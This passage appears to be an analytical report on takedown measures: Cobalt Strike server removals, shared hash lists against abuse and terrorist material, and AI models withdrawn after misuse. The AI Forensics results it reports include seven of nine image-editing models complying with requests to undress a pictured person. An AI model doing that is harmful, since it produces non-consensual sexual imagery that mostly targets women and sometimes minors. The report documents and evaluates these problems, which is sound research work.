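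Fortra measured these results itself and has an obvious interest in them. The update omits the number of copies at the start and end, the method of counting, and how long takedowns used to take. Fortra measures the time only from a server's detection, so a server that ran unnoticed for a month and disappeared three days after its discovery would count as three days.

ITPro adds a useful detail, that the 80 percent refers to copies observed on a daily basis. A daily count depends on how long servers last as well as on how many criminals set up:

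servers online on a given day ≈ new servers per day × average days each one survives

If criminals start 20 servers a day and each survives 35 days, about 700 are online at any time. If each survives only seven days, about 140 are online, a fall of 80 percent, even though criminals are starting just as many servers. The shorter lifespan would still help defenders, because criminals would keep losing contact with infected computers and have to rebuild, but a week may be long enough to complete an attack.

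### What other people counted

Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks abusive internet addresses, has published a more detailed series in its half-yearly reports on control servers. The table combines the latest report, *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2026* (2026), with the four before it. Sliver and Havoc are attack-testing tools that compete with Cobalt Strike, and the last column covers control servers for malware of every kind.

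| Half-year | Cobalt Strike | Sliver | Havoc | All control servers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| July to December 2023 | 5,628 | 800 | 140 | 15,226 |
| January to June 2024 | 3,348 | 665 | 163 | 14,248 |
| July to December 2024 | 3,737 | 495 | 192 | 13,720 |
| January to June 2025 | 4,107 | 1,177 | 458 | 17,258 |
| July to December 2025 | 3,451 | 1,904 | 515 | 21,425 |
| January to June 2026 | 1,110 | 3,008 | 357 | 14,952 |

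Spamhaus, which helped with Operation Morpheus and so is not fully independent, reported a smaller decline than Fortra's 80 percent. The number of Cobalt Strike servers it identified fell by 34 percent between late 2023 and late 2024.

The two figures could both be right. Fortra's two-year period began a few months before this series, and Spamhaus totals the servers it identified over six months, which is closer to counting new servers than counting those online on a given day. If criminals started 34 percent fewer servers and each stayed online for about 70 percent less time, the number online on a given day would fall by about 80 percent. Nobody can check this unless Fortra publishes its data.

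The largest early drop in Cobalt Strike servers, 41 percent, came in the first half of 2024. Control servers of all kinds fell by only 6 percent in that period, so the cause was probably specific to Cobalt Strike. The steady notices are a plausible explanation. Morpheus took place in the last week of June, too late to account for the drop. The count rose 12 percent in the half-year after Morpheus (Spamhaus, 2025), and Spamhaus recorded another 10 percent rise in early 2025. These figures show no lasting drop after the operation, though the count might have risen further without it.

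Recorded Future found less change. More than half of the attack-tool servers it detected in 2025 ran Cobalt Strike, down from about two-thirds in 2024. It attributes the drop partly to a "slight decline" in Cobalt Strike detections and partly to a change in its own tracking, which now covers more tools and so lowers Cobalt Strike's share even if nobody stops using it. Its totals also include some servers used for lawful security testing.

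### The collapse in 2026

The number of Cobalt Strike servers then fell by 68 percent in the first half of 2026. That brought the total fall since late 2023 to 80 percent, the same figure Fortra had given more than a year earlier. Spamhaus says it doesn't know whether the cause was the disruption campaign, a change in criminals' tactics or both.

Stricter policing by Chinese cloud companies could also account for much of the drop, if many of the Cobalt Strike servers were hosted there. The number of control servers of all kinds hosted in China fell by 58 percent over the same period, with even larger falls at the cloud companies Alibaba and Tencent, but Spamhaus doesn't break down each tool by country. The starting point may also have been unusually high. *Recap of a Suspicious Surge in Cobalt Strike*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, describes a sharp, brief increase in December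 2025 from a group of newly allocated networks.

Attackers can also make a server harder to find by disguising its traffic as ordinary web traffic. Part of any fall in the count could therefore be due to better hiding rather than fewer servers.

### Did criminals switch to other tools?

In the first half of 2026, Sliver overtook Cobalt Strike to become the most common program on the control servers that Spamhaus found. Sliver is open-source and free to download, so there is no licence to crack. A copyright claim like the one in the 2023 case would not work against someone who copies Sliver, although hosting companies can still remove servers used for crime.

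The timing is consistent with the campaign pushing criminals from Cobalt Strike to Sliver only since the middle of 2025. Since then, Sliver has risen while Cobalt Strike has fallen. Earlier, both tools fell in early 2024, Cobalt Strike by 41 percent. In late 2024, Cobalt Strike grew while Sliver fell. Both grew in early 2025, when Sliver more than doubled.

Even in 2026, Sliver only partly replaced Cobalt Strike. Cobalt Strike lost 2,341 servers from one half-year to the next, while Sliver gained 1,104, which would account for less than half of the loss even if every new Sliver server replaced a Cobalt Strike one. Havoc declined, and so did AsyncRAT and Remcos, two widely used programs for controlling other people's computers. The other criminals who stopped using Cobalt Strike may have moved to less common tools, hidden their servers better or given up.

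Brute Ratel, a commercial rival whose cracked version leaked in 2022, seems to have been a minor substitute. It entered Spamhaus's top 20 in late 2024 with 67 servers, mostly because of one criminal customer of another malware operation, and dropped out six months later.

The companies that track these tools disagree about when use of the alternatives to Cobalt Strike grew. Bridewell's *2025 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) noted a marked increase in Sliver and Brute Ratel servers during 2024, but Spamhaus saw Sliver decline that year. In 2025, Spamhaus's data showed Sliver growing fast, while Recorded Future found that another tool, RedGuard, had replaced Sliver as the fifth most common. Each company has its own methods for finding servers and keeps changing them. Use of other tools has clearly grown since 2023, but nobody has established how much of that growth came from people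 leaving Cobalt Strike.

Cobalt Strike had 80 percent fewer servers in early 2026 than in late 2023, but Cobalt Strike, Sliver and Havoc together had only 32 percent fewer. Judging the campaign by Cobalt Strike alone would therefore greatly overstate the fall in the use of such tools.

### Fewer servers or fewer victims?

None of these counts measures attacks. One server may control a single computer or a hospital system's entire network, and a criminal may lose a server before finding a victim. The total number of control servers rose by more than half between late 2024 and late 2025, so attackers in general were not short of them during the campaign.

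Fortra says that criminals now abuse cracked copies far less often, but its update gives no number of attacks to compare with the 68 that Microsoft reported in 2023. The NCA's Paul Foster called international disruptions "the most effective way to degrade the most harmful cyber criminals", but he gave no attack figures either. Recorded Future's *2024 Malicious Infrastructure Report* (2025), however, found that police action against attackers' servers often had only a temporary effect.

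Some evidence suggests that Cobalt Strike still matters to victims. Recorded Future (2026) found that in the first half of 2026, Beacon was still among the malware most often linked to what intruders do after exploiting a flaw. If Spamhaus is right that two-thirds of the servers had gone by then, the criminals who kept using it may have been the ones who did the most damage.

To find out whether harm fell, a researcher would need to know which tool the attackers used in each of many ransomware cases before and after 2023. If attacks with Cobalt Strike fell and attacks with other tools rose by the same amount, the campaign would have done little more than make criminals switch software. It could still have slowed them down while they learned a new tool.

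### Why servers were a better target than copies

Infected computers in other organisations have to be able to reach a control server, so investigators can look for it too. Censys' *Using Cobalt Strike to Find More Cobalt Strike* describes starting with a few known servers and using their security certificates to find many others. Once investigators have an address, they can usually identify a hosting company that can switch the server off.

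A single round of server removals achieves little, because criminals keep the software and can rent another server. A campaign that continues for years forces them to replace their servers repeatedly, and automated notices reduce the work for defenders. The film studios could not disrupt home use of DeCSS this way, since decrypting a DVD didn't require a network connection.

Running an open-weight model at home doesn't require an internet connection either, so an internet scan wouldn't find it. A company that rents out computers could shut down one that was running the model, but it would need a way to know what its customer was doing.

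The Cobalt Strike approach could work against someone who offers a misused model to the public, for example through a website that turns photographs into sexual images. Such a site needs an address its customers can find, so investigators can report it to its host every time it reappears. If criminals instead use a private model to plan a break-in, investigators can shut down the control server used in the attack, but the criminals will still have the model on their own machine.

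## Shared hash lists against child abuse and terrorist material

When a host removes a file after a complaint, the file has already been online. If the host keeps a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file), it can check later uploads and block new copies before anyone sees them. Companies share these hashes on a large scale for child sexual abuse images and terrorist propaganda, so that once one company identifies a file, the others can recognise it.

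### Exact and perceptual hashes

An exact hash identifies a single file. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse images online and gets them removed, says in *Our Methodology and Data Standards* that changing one pixel of an image gives it a completely different hash. Any other edit has the same effect, including further training of an AI model's weights. Exact hashes almost never produce a false match, but they miss many copies. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019) notes that images and videos often pick up watermarks, captions or a new format as people share them.

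A perceptual hash records roughly what an image looks like. The most widely used system for detecting child abuse images is Microsoft's PhotoDNA. It first turns a picture grey and shrinks it to 400 by 400 pixels, as *Do You See What I See?* (2022) explains. This removes colour and fine detail, so two versions of one picture have similar hashes. PhotoDNA does the same with selected frames of a video.

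Some perceptual hashes, such as Facebook's PDQ, are strings of bits (ones and zeros). *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) gives the usual way to compare two of them:

difference = number of differing bits ÷ total number of bits

The images count as a match if the difference is below a threshold that somebody has chosen. Here is an invented example with 16 bits:

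- Listed image: 1011 0010 1110 0101
- Resaved copy: 1011 0110 1110 0001

The strings differ in the sixth and fourteenth positions, so the difference is 2 ÷ 16, or 0.125. Suppose people upload two more pictures, a copy filmed from a screen and an unrelated holiday photograph.

| Upload | Differing bits | Difference | Threshold of 0.2 | Threshold of 0.35 |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Resaved copy | 2 | 0.125 | Match | Match |
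| Holiday photograph | 4 | 0.25 | No match | False match |
| Copy filmed from a screen | 5 | 0.3125 | Missed | Match |

The lower threshold misses the filmed copy, and the higher one catches it but also flags the holiday photograph. No threshold gets all three right, because the photograph's hash happens to be closer than the filmed copy's to the hash of the listed image. Real hashes are much longer (PDQ has 256 bits), so such coincidences are far rarer, but whoever sets the threshold still has to balance missed copies against false matches.

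Even a very low error rate matters on a large service. If a service checks a billion innocent uploads a day and wrongly matches one in ten million, it produces 100 false matches a day. If people also upload 100 listed images that day and the check finds 90, more than half of the 190 flagged uploads are innocent, so a person should look at a match before the company accuses anyone of a crime.

### From an analyst to an upload check

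At the IWF, a human assessor looks at each image or video and grades its severity, and a separate team reviews the assessments (IWF's *All-time hash data*). When the assessor classifies an image as criminal, the charity's software automatically creates a hash (IWF's *Our Dynamic Lists*). The hash goes onto a list that member companies use to check files on their services. It also goes to CAID, the British police database of child abuse images, where it can help investigators.

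The terrorist list belongs to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit organisation that Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) describes a similar route, with a company taking the analyst's place. A member finds terrorist material on its own service, hashes it and adds the hash to the shared database with labels that describe the material. When somebody uploads the same material to a second member's service, that company's check finds the match and flags the upload for human review. The second company then applies its own rules, so a new hash does not by itself remove anything from another member's service.

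Neither system requires companies to send each other the images. GIFCT says nobody can reconstruct the original from a hash, but its report for the previous year, GIFCT (2025), called this only "extremely difficult". The earlier wording is safer because researchers have been studying ways to reverse perceptual hashes.

### Child abuse images: a crime almost everywhere

Child sexual abuse images are illegal to possess or share in nearly every country, and people hardly ever have an innocent reason to post one. So companies in different countries can use the same hash list with little argument about what belongs on it.

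The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private non-profit organisation, is the main keeper of hash lists in the United States. American companies must report any child abuse material they find to NCMEC's CyberTipline, but federal law does not require them to search for it. NCMEC has handled more than 226 million reports since the tipline began, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026).

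The number of reports depends heavily on what the law requires companies to report. The REPORT Act extended the reporting requirement to child sex trafficking and online enticement. Trafficking reports then rose from 5,976 in early 2024 to 62,891 in the first half of 2025, and NCMEC attributes much of that rise to the new requirement, according to HSToday's *Surge in Online Crimes Against Children Driven by AI*. The tenfold increase in reports therefore does not mean that trafficking itself increased tenfold.

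In 2025, the IWF assessed 514,831 images and videos of child sexual abuse, of which 317,101 were new to it. Counts of exact hashes overstate the number of different pictures because each slightly altered copy gets its own hash.

### Terrorist material: who decides what counts

No comparable agreement exists about terrorism. When the companies set up their database, they limited it to material from organisations on a United Nations sanctions list. Nearly all the hashes therefore concerned groups such as al-Qaeda, the Taliban and Islamic State, according to GIFCT (2021). Manifestos by white supremacist attackers did not qualify, even when sympathisers shared them widely.

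GIFCT has since widened the rules twice. In 2019 it admitted footage that attackers make of their own violence, and after a 2021 review it admitted attackers' manifestos, branded propaganda and links to terrorist material. GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022) gives three ways for an item to qualify:

- It comes from a group on the UN list.
- An attacker or accomplice made it, and GIFCT has formally activated its emergency procedure for that attack.
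- It comes from a non-governmental group that has a recognisable symbol or slogan and an ideology based on hatred of a protected category of people, and the item itself calls for violence.

The third route excludes official government bodies such as a national military. It also excludes violent groups whose ideology is not about hatred of a protected category, unless the UN has listed them.

Critics say that relying on the UN list skews the database, because the list includes only groups that governments have agreed to sanction. An article from GNET, GIFCT's own research arm, makes this argument. GIFCT acknowledges a bias towards Islamist extremism in counterterrorism generally and gives that as one reason for widening its rules.

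At the end of 2025, the database held about 2.4 million hashes of roughly 408,000 distinct items, or nearly six per item. Members had added about 123,500 hashes during the year, yet the number of distinct items was the same as a year earlier. Removals may have offset additions, or many of the new hashes may describe material already in the database. Either way, the total number of hashes is a poor guide to how much distinct material the database covers.

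About three-quarters of the behavioural labels on those hashes are for glorification of terrorist acts, probably the category that depends most on context. One account may post a clip to glorify an attack while another uses the same clip in a news report or a condemnation, and a company can't distinguish these uses from the hash alone.

Membership grew from 33 to 39 companies in 2025. Seven companies joined, including TikTok, Snap, Roblox, GitHub and the AI developer Anthropic. X (formerly Twitter), a founding member, left to concentrate on its own safety work. A company can be a member without using the hashes. GIFCT lists 23 companies and services that have connected to the database or are in the process of connecting, and the list doesn't include TikTok or Snap.

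### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the first attack live on Facebook. The video had fewer than 200 views during the broadcast and about 4,000 by the time Facebook removed it. The first user report arrived 29 minutes after the broadcast began and 12 minutes after it ended. Before Facebook knew of the video, somebody on the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site.

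A hash list could not have stopped the original video, because no hash of it existed. Facebook's AI detection also failed to catch it. Guy Rosen, then a Facebook vice-president, explained that such systems need thousands of examples to learn from and that videos like this one were rare (Rosen (2019), in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*).

Facebook then hashed the video and began matching uploads against the hash. Rosen's figures for the first 24 hours agree with those in *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019), an earlier post by one of the company's lawyers.

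| What Facebook did with copies | Number |
|---|---:|
| Blocked at upload | More than 1.2 million |
| Removed after posting | About 300,000 |
| Total removed | About 1.5 million |

Of the copies that Facebook caught, 300,000 out of 1.5 million, or 20 percent, got past the upload check and were online for some time. The true share that got through must be higher, because the total leaves out copies that Facebook never found:

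share blocked at upload = 1.2 million ÷ (1.5 million + copies never found)

Facebook blocked 80 percent of the copies if it found them all, or 67 percent if it missed another 300,000, and outsiders cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth.

The count also omits how many people watched the 300,000 copies. Facebook published views only for the original, and a copy that stays up for ten seconds does far less harm than one that stays up all day. The figures count uploads, so somebody who tried five times is counted five times, and blocking may have raised the total by prompting people to try again. The figures also cover only one day on Facebook's own services.

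Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct variants of the video and shared them with other companies through GIFCT. People had filmed television screens with their phones, recorded their computer screens, or cut the footage to a new length. Some variants looked so different that Facebook started matching the soundtrack instead.

### Later attacks

GIFCT created an emergency procedure after the Christchurch attack. When it activates the procedure for footage made by an attacker, members can add hashes of that footage under a label for the attack. The number of hashes under each label allows a rough comparison between attacks.

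| Attack | Date | Hashes in the database, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---:|
| Christchurch, New Zealand | March 2019 | 90,772 |
| Halle, Germany | October 2019 | 32,258 |
| Buffalo, United States | May 2022 | 46,280 |
| Udaipur, India | June 2022 | 119,764 |
| Louisville, United States | April 2023 | 3 |
| Odintsovo, Russia | December 2025 | 6,652 |

A gunman live-streamed the racist attack on a supermarket in Buffalo, as the Christchurch attacker had done. The Buffalo attack has about half as many hashes as Christchurch, but a video of a killing that two men in Udaipur released six weeks after Buffalo now has more than Christchurch. The lower count for Buffalo therefore may not mean that companies had become better at stopping copies before people could produce new versions.

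Hash counts are hard to interpret. A low count could mean that a video hardly spread or that few companies hashed it, while a high count could mean that the video circulated in many versions or that members were diligent about hashing it. Hash counts also don't measure how many uploads companies blocked, so there is no figure for Buffalo to compare with the 20 percent for Christchurch.

GIFCT activated its procedure 14 times in 2025, though most activations involved no attacker footage and so no hash sharing. It activated the version for attackers' footage twice more in the summer of 2026, for events in Montreal and Schongau, Germany (GIFCT's *News & Updates*). GIFCT's board must formally approve each such activation. This protects against hasty additions, but even a few hours' delay would matter, since Facebook removed its 1.5 million copies within a day.

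### Material that a list cannot match

An item can't be listed until someone finds it. Of the images the IWF assessed in 2025, 62 percent were new. New material is probably a smaller share of what circulates, because analysts don't reassess exact duplicates. Even so, checks against the IWF's list could not have recognised hundreds of thousands of these images when they first appeared.

AI models make this problem worse because they can produce new images faster than analysts can grade them. The IWF found 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, according to The Christian Institute's *AI-made child abuse videos see 260-fold increase*. Many use pictures of real victims. A hash list can stop people from reposting a generated video, but the person who made it can make another.

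End-to-end encryption prevents a messaging company from checking files against a hash list on its servers, because only the sender and the recipient can read the files. The company could instead check each file on the user's phone before encrypting it, but this would require users to run software that reports on them, and opponents regard it as surveillance of private devices.

Many sites don't check uploads, and some hosts are slow to respond to complaints. INHOPE, an international network of hotlines for reporting abuse images, says having a member hotline in the country can cut removal times from as long as 41 days to as little as 1.4 days (*Annual Report*). These figures are extremes, so the typical benefit must be smaller.

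Cost is one reason companies don't use hash lists, and list-keepers can help with it. The IWF has built Image Intercept, a service that lets small companies and start-ups use its list without being members. This won't help with sites whose owners want the material there.

### False matches, appeals and oversight

A wrongful removal can happen because two different pictures have similar hashes, as in the example above. It can also happen because the original assessor made a mistake, or because the match is correct but the company ignores the context. Better hashing would reduce only the first kind of error.

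More than 800 scientists and researchers signed an open letter telling the European Parliament that current systems could not reliably detect even known abuse images across hundreds of millions of users, and warning of many false matches and misses (Help Net Security's *EU Parliament backs extension of CSAM detection rules until 2027* (2026)). Markéta Gregorová, a Czech member of the Parliament who opposes general scanning, says that companies have blocked people's accounts because of false reports, according to Lupa.cz's *Jednání o Chat Control 1.0 neuspěla*. She did not cite cases, and companies publish too little to determine how often this happens.

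GIFCT requires its members to let users appeal. But the appeal goes to the company that removed the post, and the user may never learn that a shared list was involved. Winning an appeal on one service doesn't delete the hash from the shared list, so another service can still flag the same picture.

GIFCT members can correct each other by recording whether they agree with a hash. Only about 2 percent of hashes had any feedback at the end of 2025, the same share as a year earlier, and nearly all of it was agreement. That could mean that the database is accurate, or that members comment mainly on easy cases. GIFCT says it wants to remove barriers to feedback.

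Some mistakes may be impossible to correct. A company has to delete the original picture after a period set by its privacy rules. GIFCT lets members withdraw a hash once they no longer hold the picture but does not require it, so a hash can stay on the list when its contributor can no longer check it.

Outside oversight is also limited. Only GIFCT and members that have signed its information-sharing agreement can use the database. The technology companies on GIFCT's board govern the list they use, with advice from a committee of academics, governments and civil society groups. GIFCT commissioned a review from START, an American centre for terrorism research, which recommended ways to make the database more transparent and accurate. GIFCT promised to act on them during 2025 (GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*). An independent auditor with access to a random sample of hashes and the original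 pictures would be a better safeguard, at least for items that members still hold.

Lists of child abuse images are harder to audit because ordinary researchers can't lawfully collect the images, so the public has to rely on the list-keepers' own quality checks. This is less worrying than it would be for terrorist propaganda because the legal definition of child abuse images is narrow, though a false accusation is far more damaging.

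### The rules on scanning in 2026

European Union law protects the confidentiality of private messages, so a messaging company needs an exemption before it can scan them for abuse images. Since 2021, a temporary exemption has allowed companies to scan voluntarily.

The exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026 after the European Parliament and the member states failed to agree on an extension. In March, the Parliament had wanted to limit scanning to known images and flagged material, and to people whom a judicial authority reasonably suspected. The Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval to a new exemption on 23 July. It lasts until 3 April 2028, according to Bicer's *EU reinstates temporary rules allowing online child abuse detection* (2026). CP24's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026) reported that it does not apply to encrypted messaging services.

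Mondaq's *Chat Control* describes the Parliament's vote on 9 July as another rejection, by 311 votes to 228, whereas the Council says it accepted amendments the Parliament had adopted.

If companies stopped scanning messages in Europe during the 16-week gap but continued elsewhere, researchers could use a difference-in-differences comparison to estimate how many reports depend on scanning. The comparison would not show whether more abuse images circulated during those weeks.

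A permanent EU law has been under negotiation since May 2022. The original proposal would let a court or independent authority order a company to scan for up to 24 months, and could cover encrypted services. In 2023 the Parliament voted to exclude encrypted services. In October 2025 Denmark, which then chaired the Council, proposed dropping compulsory scanning and making the voluntary system permanent.

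Britain has gone further towards compelling online services to act. Its Online Safety Act requires them to deal with illegal material, and the regulator Ofcom enforces the Act. Ofcom's first codes of practice recommended hash matching for higher-risk file-sharing sites and some other large services, but not for private messages. The IWF says it built Image Intercept to help companies comply with the Act (IWF's *Trustees’ Annual Report & Accounts* (2025)). In November 2026 the IWF announced that Ofcom was making more sites guard against the spread of child abuse images.

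### Who is stopped

Rosen divided the people who spread altered copies of the Christchurch video into two groups. A "core community of bad actors" kept uploading versions edited to avoid detection. A much broader group changed the video by accident, for example by filming it on a television and sending the clip to a friend. Some were curious, and others wanted to condemn the attack.

Casual users could therefore get past the check without trying to. Rosen contrasted this with official propaganda from groups such as Islamic State, which goes mainly to committed followers. News channels don't rebroadcast it and ordinary people rarely share it, so it appears in fewer versions and Facebook had matched it more effectively. The number of people who handle a file may affect how well an upload check works as much as their determination to evade it.

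Most of the 1.2 million uploads that Facebook blocked probably came from people who were not especially committed to spreading the video, but Facebook did not publish a breakdown or report what the uploaders did next. Someone who wanted to show the video to friends might have given up or sent a link to another site.

Committed distributors have other channels. The link on 8chan, for example, led to a file-sharing site, where Facebook's upload check had no effect. The IWF found 15,031 commercial child abuse sites in 2025, 114 percent more than in 2024, according to The Star's *Websites selling child sex abuse doubled in 2025, watchdog says* (2026). Some of that rise may reflect more searching. Someone who runs their own site can decide not to check uploads, so only the companies that supply the site's server, web address or payments can put pressure on it.

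Hash matching can still catch determined people when they are careless. In the United States, a confirmed match leads to a report that can reach the police, so an offender who uploads one known image to an ordinary cloud account may face an investigation.

Partial success also helps more here than it did against DeCSS, where one surviving copy could still do everything the program did. Each time someone shares an abuse image, they harm the child in it again, and each viewing of an attacker's video gives him more of the audience he wanted. Blocking four out of five copies therefore reduces the harm, though by less than four-fifths if the copies that get through are the most viewed.

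## AI models withdrawn or removed after release

Since 2022, hosts and developers have taken down several AI models that people had already downloaded. Most of these removals followed a leak, a public outcry or pressure from another company. The clearest case of a developer withdrawing a model over misuse came in September 2025, when Microsoft pulled part of a speech program. In that case and several others, somebody soon reposted the files.

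### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 the machine-learning researcher Yannic Kilcher released GPT-4chan, a language model trained largely on hate speech and memes from the message board 4chan, according to *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022). He had also let the model write more than 30,000 posts on 4chan. He put the weights on Hugging Face.

In *Decision to Post*, a discussion on GPT-4chan's Hugging Face page, the user KCramer asked Yannic Kilcher why he had deployed the model on a public forum. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, replied that the company disapproved of the experiment but had decided to keep the model. He said that its page carried warnings, that Hugging Face had disabled the feature for trying it in a browser, and that researchers might learn something from it. Others objected that the danger came from people who downloaded the weights and automated them, and that the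 model had already been downloaded more than a thousand times. Hugging Face quickly released a feature that restricted access to the files, then disabled downloads altogether.

In a second discussion, *Conditions for availability*, the company said it would block the model indefinitely because no licence or gate could ensure that only researchers used it. By then, copies were on the Internet Archive and circulating by torrent. The discussion stayed public, including messages that said where to find the copies, so the block did little to stop anyone who read them.

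The block may still have discouraged imitators. In *GPT4chan Series Release*, a user announcing new models trained on 4chan posts wrote that nobody had made a serious one for a long time after the original. This may also be because few people wanted one.

Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face a few weeks before the release, and a staff member wrote that the company should have asked him to wait.

### LLaMA and Meta's takedown notices

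On 24 February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for access and agreed to a noncommercial licence. About a week later, a torrent of the whole package appeared on 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Users put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent takedown requests.

In a notice to GitHub dated 20 March, Meta (2023) claimed copyright in the material and complained about a project that helped people download it. GitHub applied the notice to the project's entire network of 403 repositories, under the same rule it later used for Yuzu. The notice could not affect the torrent, which did not depend on GitHub.

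Meta could send these notices because, unlike a developer that uses a permissive licence, it had never given the public permission to copy LLaMA.

### Microsoft's voice model and two other withdrawals

On 25 August 2025 Microsoft released VibeVoice-TTS, which turns a script into a conversation between up to four voices and can imitate a voice from a recording. On 5 September, Microsoft said in a notice in *VibeVoice* (2025) that it had removed the tool's code after discovering people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". The notice did not describe the misuse, but the same page warns that people could use realistic synthetic speech for impersonation and fraud.

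Microsoft withdrew only part of the release. It removed the larger model's weights, according to *vibevoice-models*, the notes to a collection of copies. It also disabled the online demonstration, but its page still links to the weights of a smaller model. Both models had the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and share them.

Other people had saved copies of the program before Microsoft explained the removal. vibevoice-community (2025), a group that maintains a fork, dates its backup to 4 September. By 11 September, a copy of the larger model posted by a user called aoi-ot showed about 18,200 downloads. In August 2026, a version of that model was still on Hugging Face under an account named vibevoice. Anyone who knew the model's name could have found it after the removal, but we cannot tell whether fewer people obtained it then, because we have no earlier download figures for Microsoft's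 own page.

Microsoft seems to have been more careful with its next speech model, released that December. According to vibevoice-community, it offers preset voices instead of voice cloning. That at least avoids giving impersonators a newer tool.

Microsoft had also withdrawn a language model, WizardLM-2, soon after its release in 2024, and other people re-uploaded it.

Later in 2024, Runway removed the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face. Two AI safety experts had been asking companies why they hosted models that people used to make child sexual abuse images. They wrote in IEEE Spectrum that the removal was "seemingly" a response to their questions. If their inference is right, Runway also withdrew weights because of misuse.

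### Models that imitate one person

A general image model can't reliably draw someone who rarely appears in its training data. People get around this with LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), small files that adjust a general model for a particular purpose, such as producing pictures of one real person.

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, a study for the Oxford Internet Institute, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) analysed the names, tags and descriptions of models on Hugging Face and on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. They found almost 35,000 models of identifiable people, mostly on Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022, or more than 400 per model on average. According to a summary in Fraunhofer AISEC's *Deepfakes on Demand*, about 96 percent of the models depicted women, and many showed signs that their makers intended them for sexual images, which the sites' terms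 prohibited.

A count based on descriptions misses models whose uploaders hid their purpose. It also can't show what people made with the files.

In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported. Civitai needed the processors to collect money from its customers, so the threat of losing them was enough, without a court order or a copyright claim. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, found that the site deleted at least 50,000 models. The Oxford team had counted fewer, presumably because people had added models since and the two teams identified them differently.

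Civitai gave uploaders some warning before deleting the files, and users had already begun organising an archive on the chat service Discord. By July, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face, about a tenth of the known total. The number of surviving models must be higher, because the archivists were still uploading and people could have kept others privately. The archivists may also have saved the most popular models first, so that tenth could have accounted for much more than a tenth of the use.

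The copies were harder to find than the originals. Their names on Hugging Face did not indicate who the models depicted, so searching for a celebrity would not find them, and users relied on an index that the archivists kept elsewhere. This probably kept people who were only browsing from finding the copies, but not those who had joined the archive group.

The vague names also hid the models from moderators, but Hugging Face could have found any unaltered copy by comparing the hashes of the deleted models with every file on its site. Civitai records an exact hash of every file, and the Zurich researchers had the hashes of the deleted models. 404 Media used their data to trace the copies.

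### What Hugging Face did about them

Hugging Face's rules prohibit sexual content made "without explicit consent" and any sexual content involving minors. When 404 Media examined the rules in 2025, the rules did not explicitly forbid models of real people. Such models have lawful uses, including satire, and produce sexual images only if someone asks for them. Two of the re-uploaded models depicted Vladimir Putin, but the great majority depicted female celebrities.

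Hugging Face relied heavily on complaints. In Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, its spokeswoman said that staff were always looking for content that broke the guidelines, and asked people to report any they found. She did not answer when asked if the company was searching for these models itself. Hugging Face removed some of the models after Transformer sent it links in July 2025.

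A year later, Hugging Face still hosted many similar models. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found one user with more than a dozen models for making fake nudes of prominent people in and around politics. Their filenames showed that they were meant for use with a model known mainly for pornography, which made them a clearer violation of the company's rules than models that only reproduce a person's likeness. Most of the users from the 2025 investigation still appeared to have accounts, although Hugging Face had removed some or all of their files.

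If a host removes files but leaves the accounts open, the same people can upload more. Closing their accounts would be a stronger measure, but someone banned from Hugging Face could open a new account.

The law was also incomplete. In June 2026 it was illegal in both Britain and the United States to share sexual images of someone without consent, and illegal in Britain and some American states to create them. Neither country had an explicit ban in force on distributing the tools, though Britain had passed one that had yet to take effect.

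### Apps that undress a photograph

Newer image-editing models can alter a photograph of anyone, so a user no longer needs a separate model made for that person. Hugging Face also hosts "Spaces", small apps that let people run a model on a web page for free, without installing anything. Unlike a downloaded model, a Space stops working when Hugging Face removes it.

In July 2026 the watchdog AI Forensics published *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), an investigation of these apps that reports the following tests.

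| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Reviewing the code of popular Spaces that generate images or video | 3% checked what they produced; none checked the user's request or uploaded picture |
| Asking the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces to undress an AI-generated person | Seven of the nine complied |
| Running their own image-editing Spaces for a week and recording requests | 73% of 1,081 different requests were sexual |

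About 650 of the sexual requests made in one week (83 percent) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 95 percent of those people were women. About 50 of the sexual requests (6.7 percent) targeted a minor. The researchers' Spaces never produced an image and returned an error message to everyone.

Bouchaud and Semenzin reasonably call the 73 percent a lower bound for such apps, because they had not advertised theirs for sexual use, but the experiment could also have inflated the figure. People who got an error might have reworded the request and tried again, and removing duplicates would not catch the new wording. People turned away by one app may also have looked for others. A language model sorted the requests, the researchers checked only a sample, and nobody knows how many of the pictures showed real people. The experiment is strong evidence that people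 try to use ordinary editing apps in this way, but weaker evidence of how common such requests are across Hugging Face.

Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to Delangue on 30 July. In her letter (Joint Economic Committee, 2026), she cited press reports that Hugging Face had admitted a "gap" in some developers' safeguards but said it was technically unable to filter requests or scan images across the whole site. She asked how many tools the company had identified and removed, and requested a reply by 20 August. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the French government's commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom.

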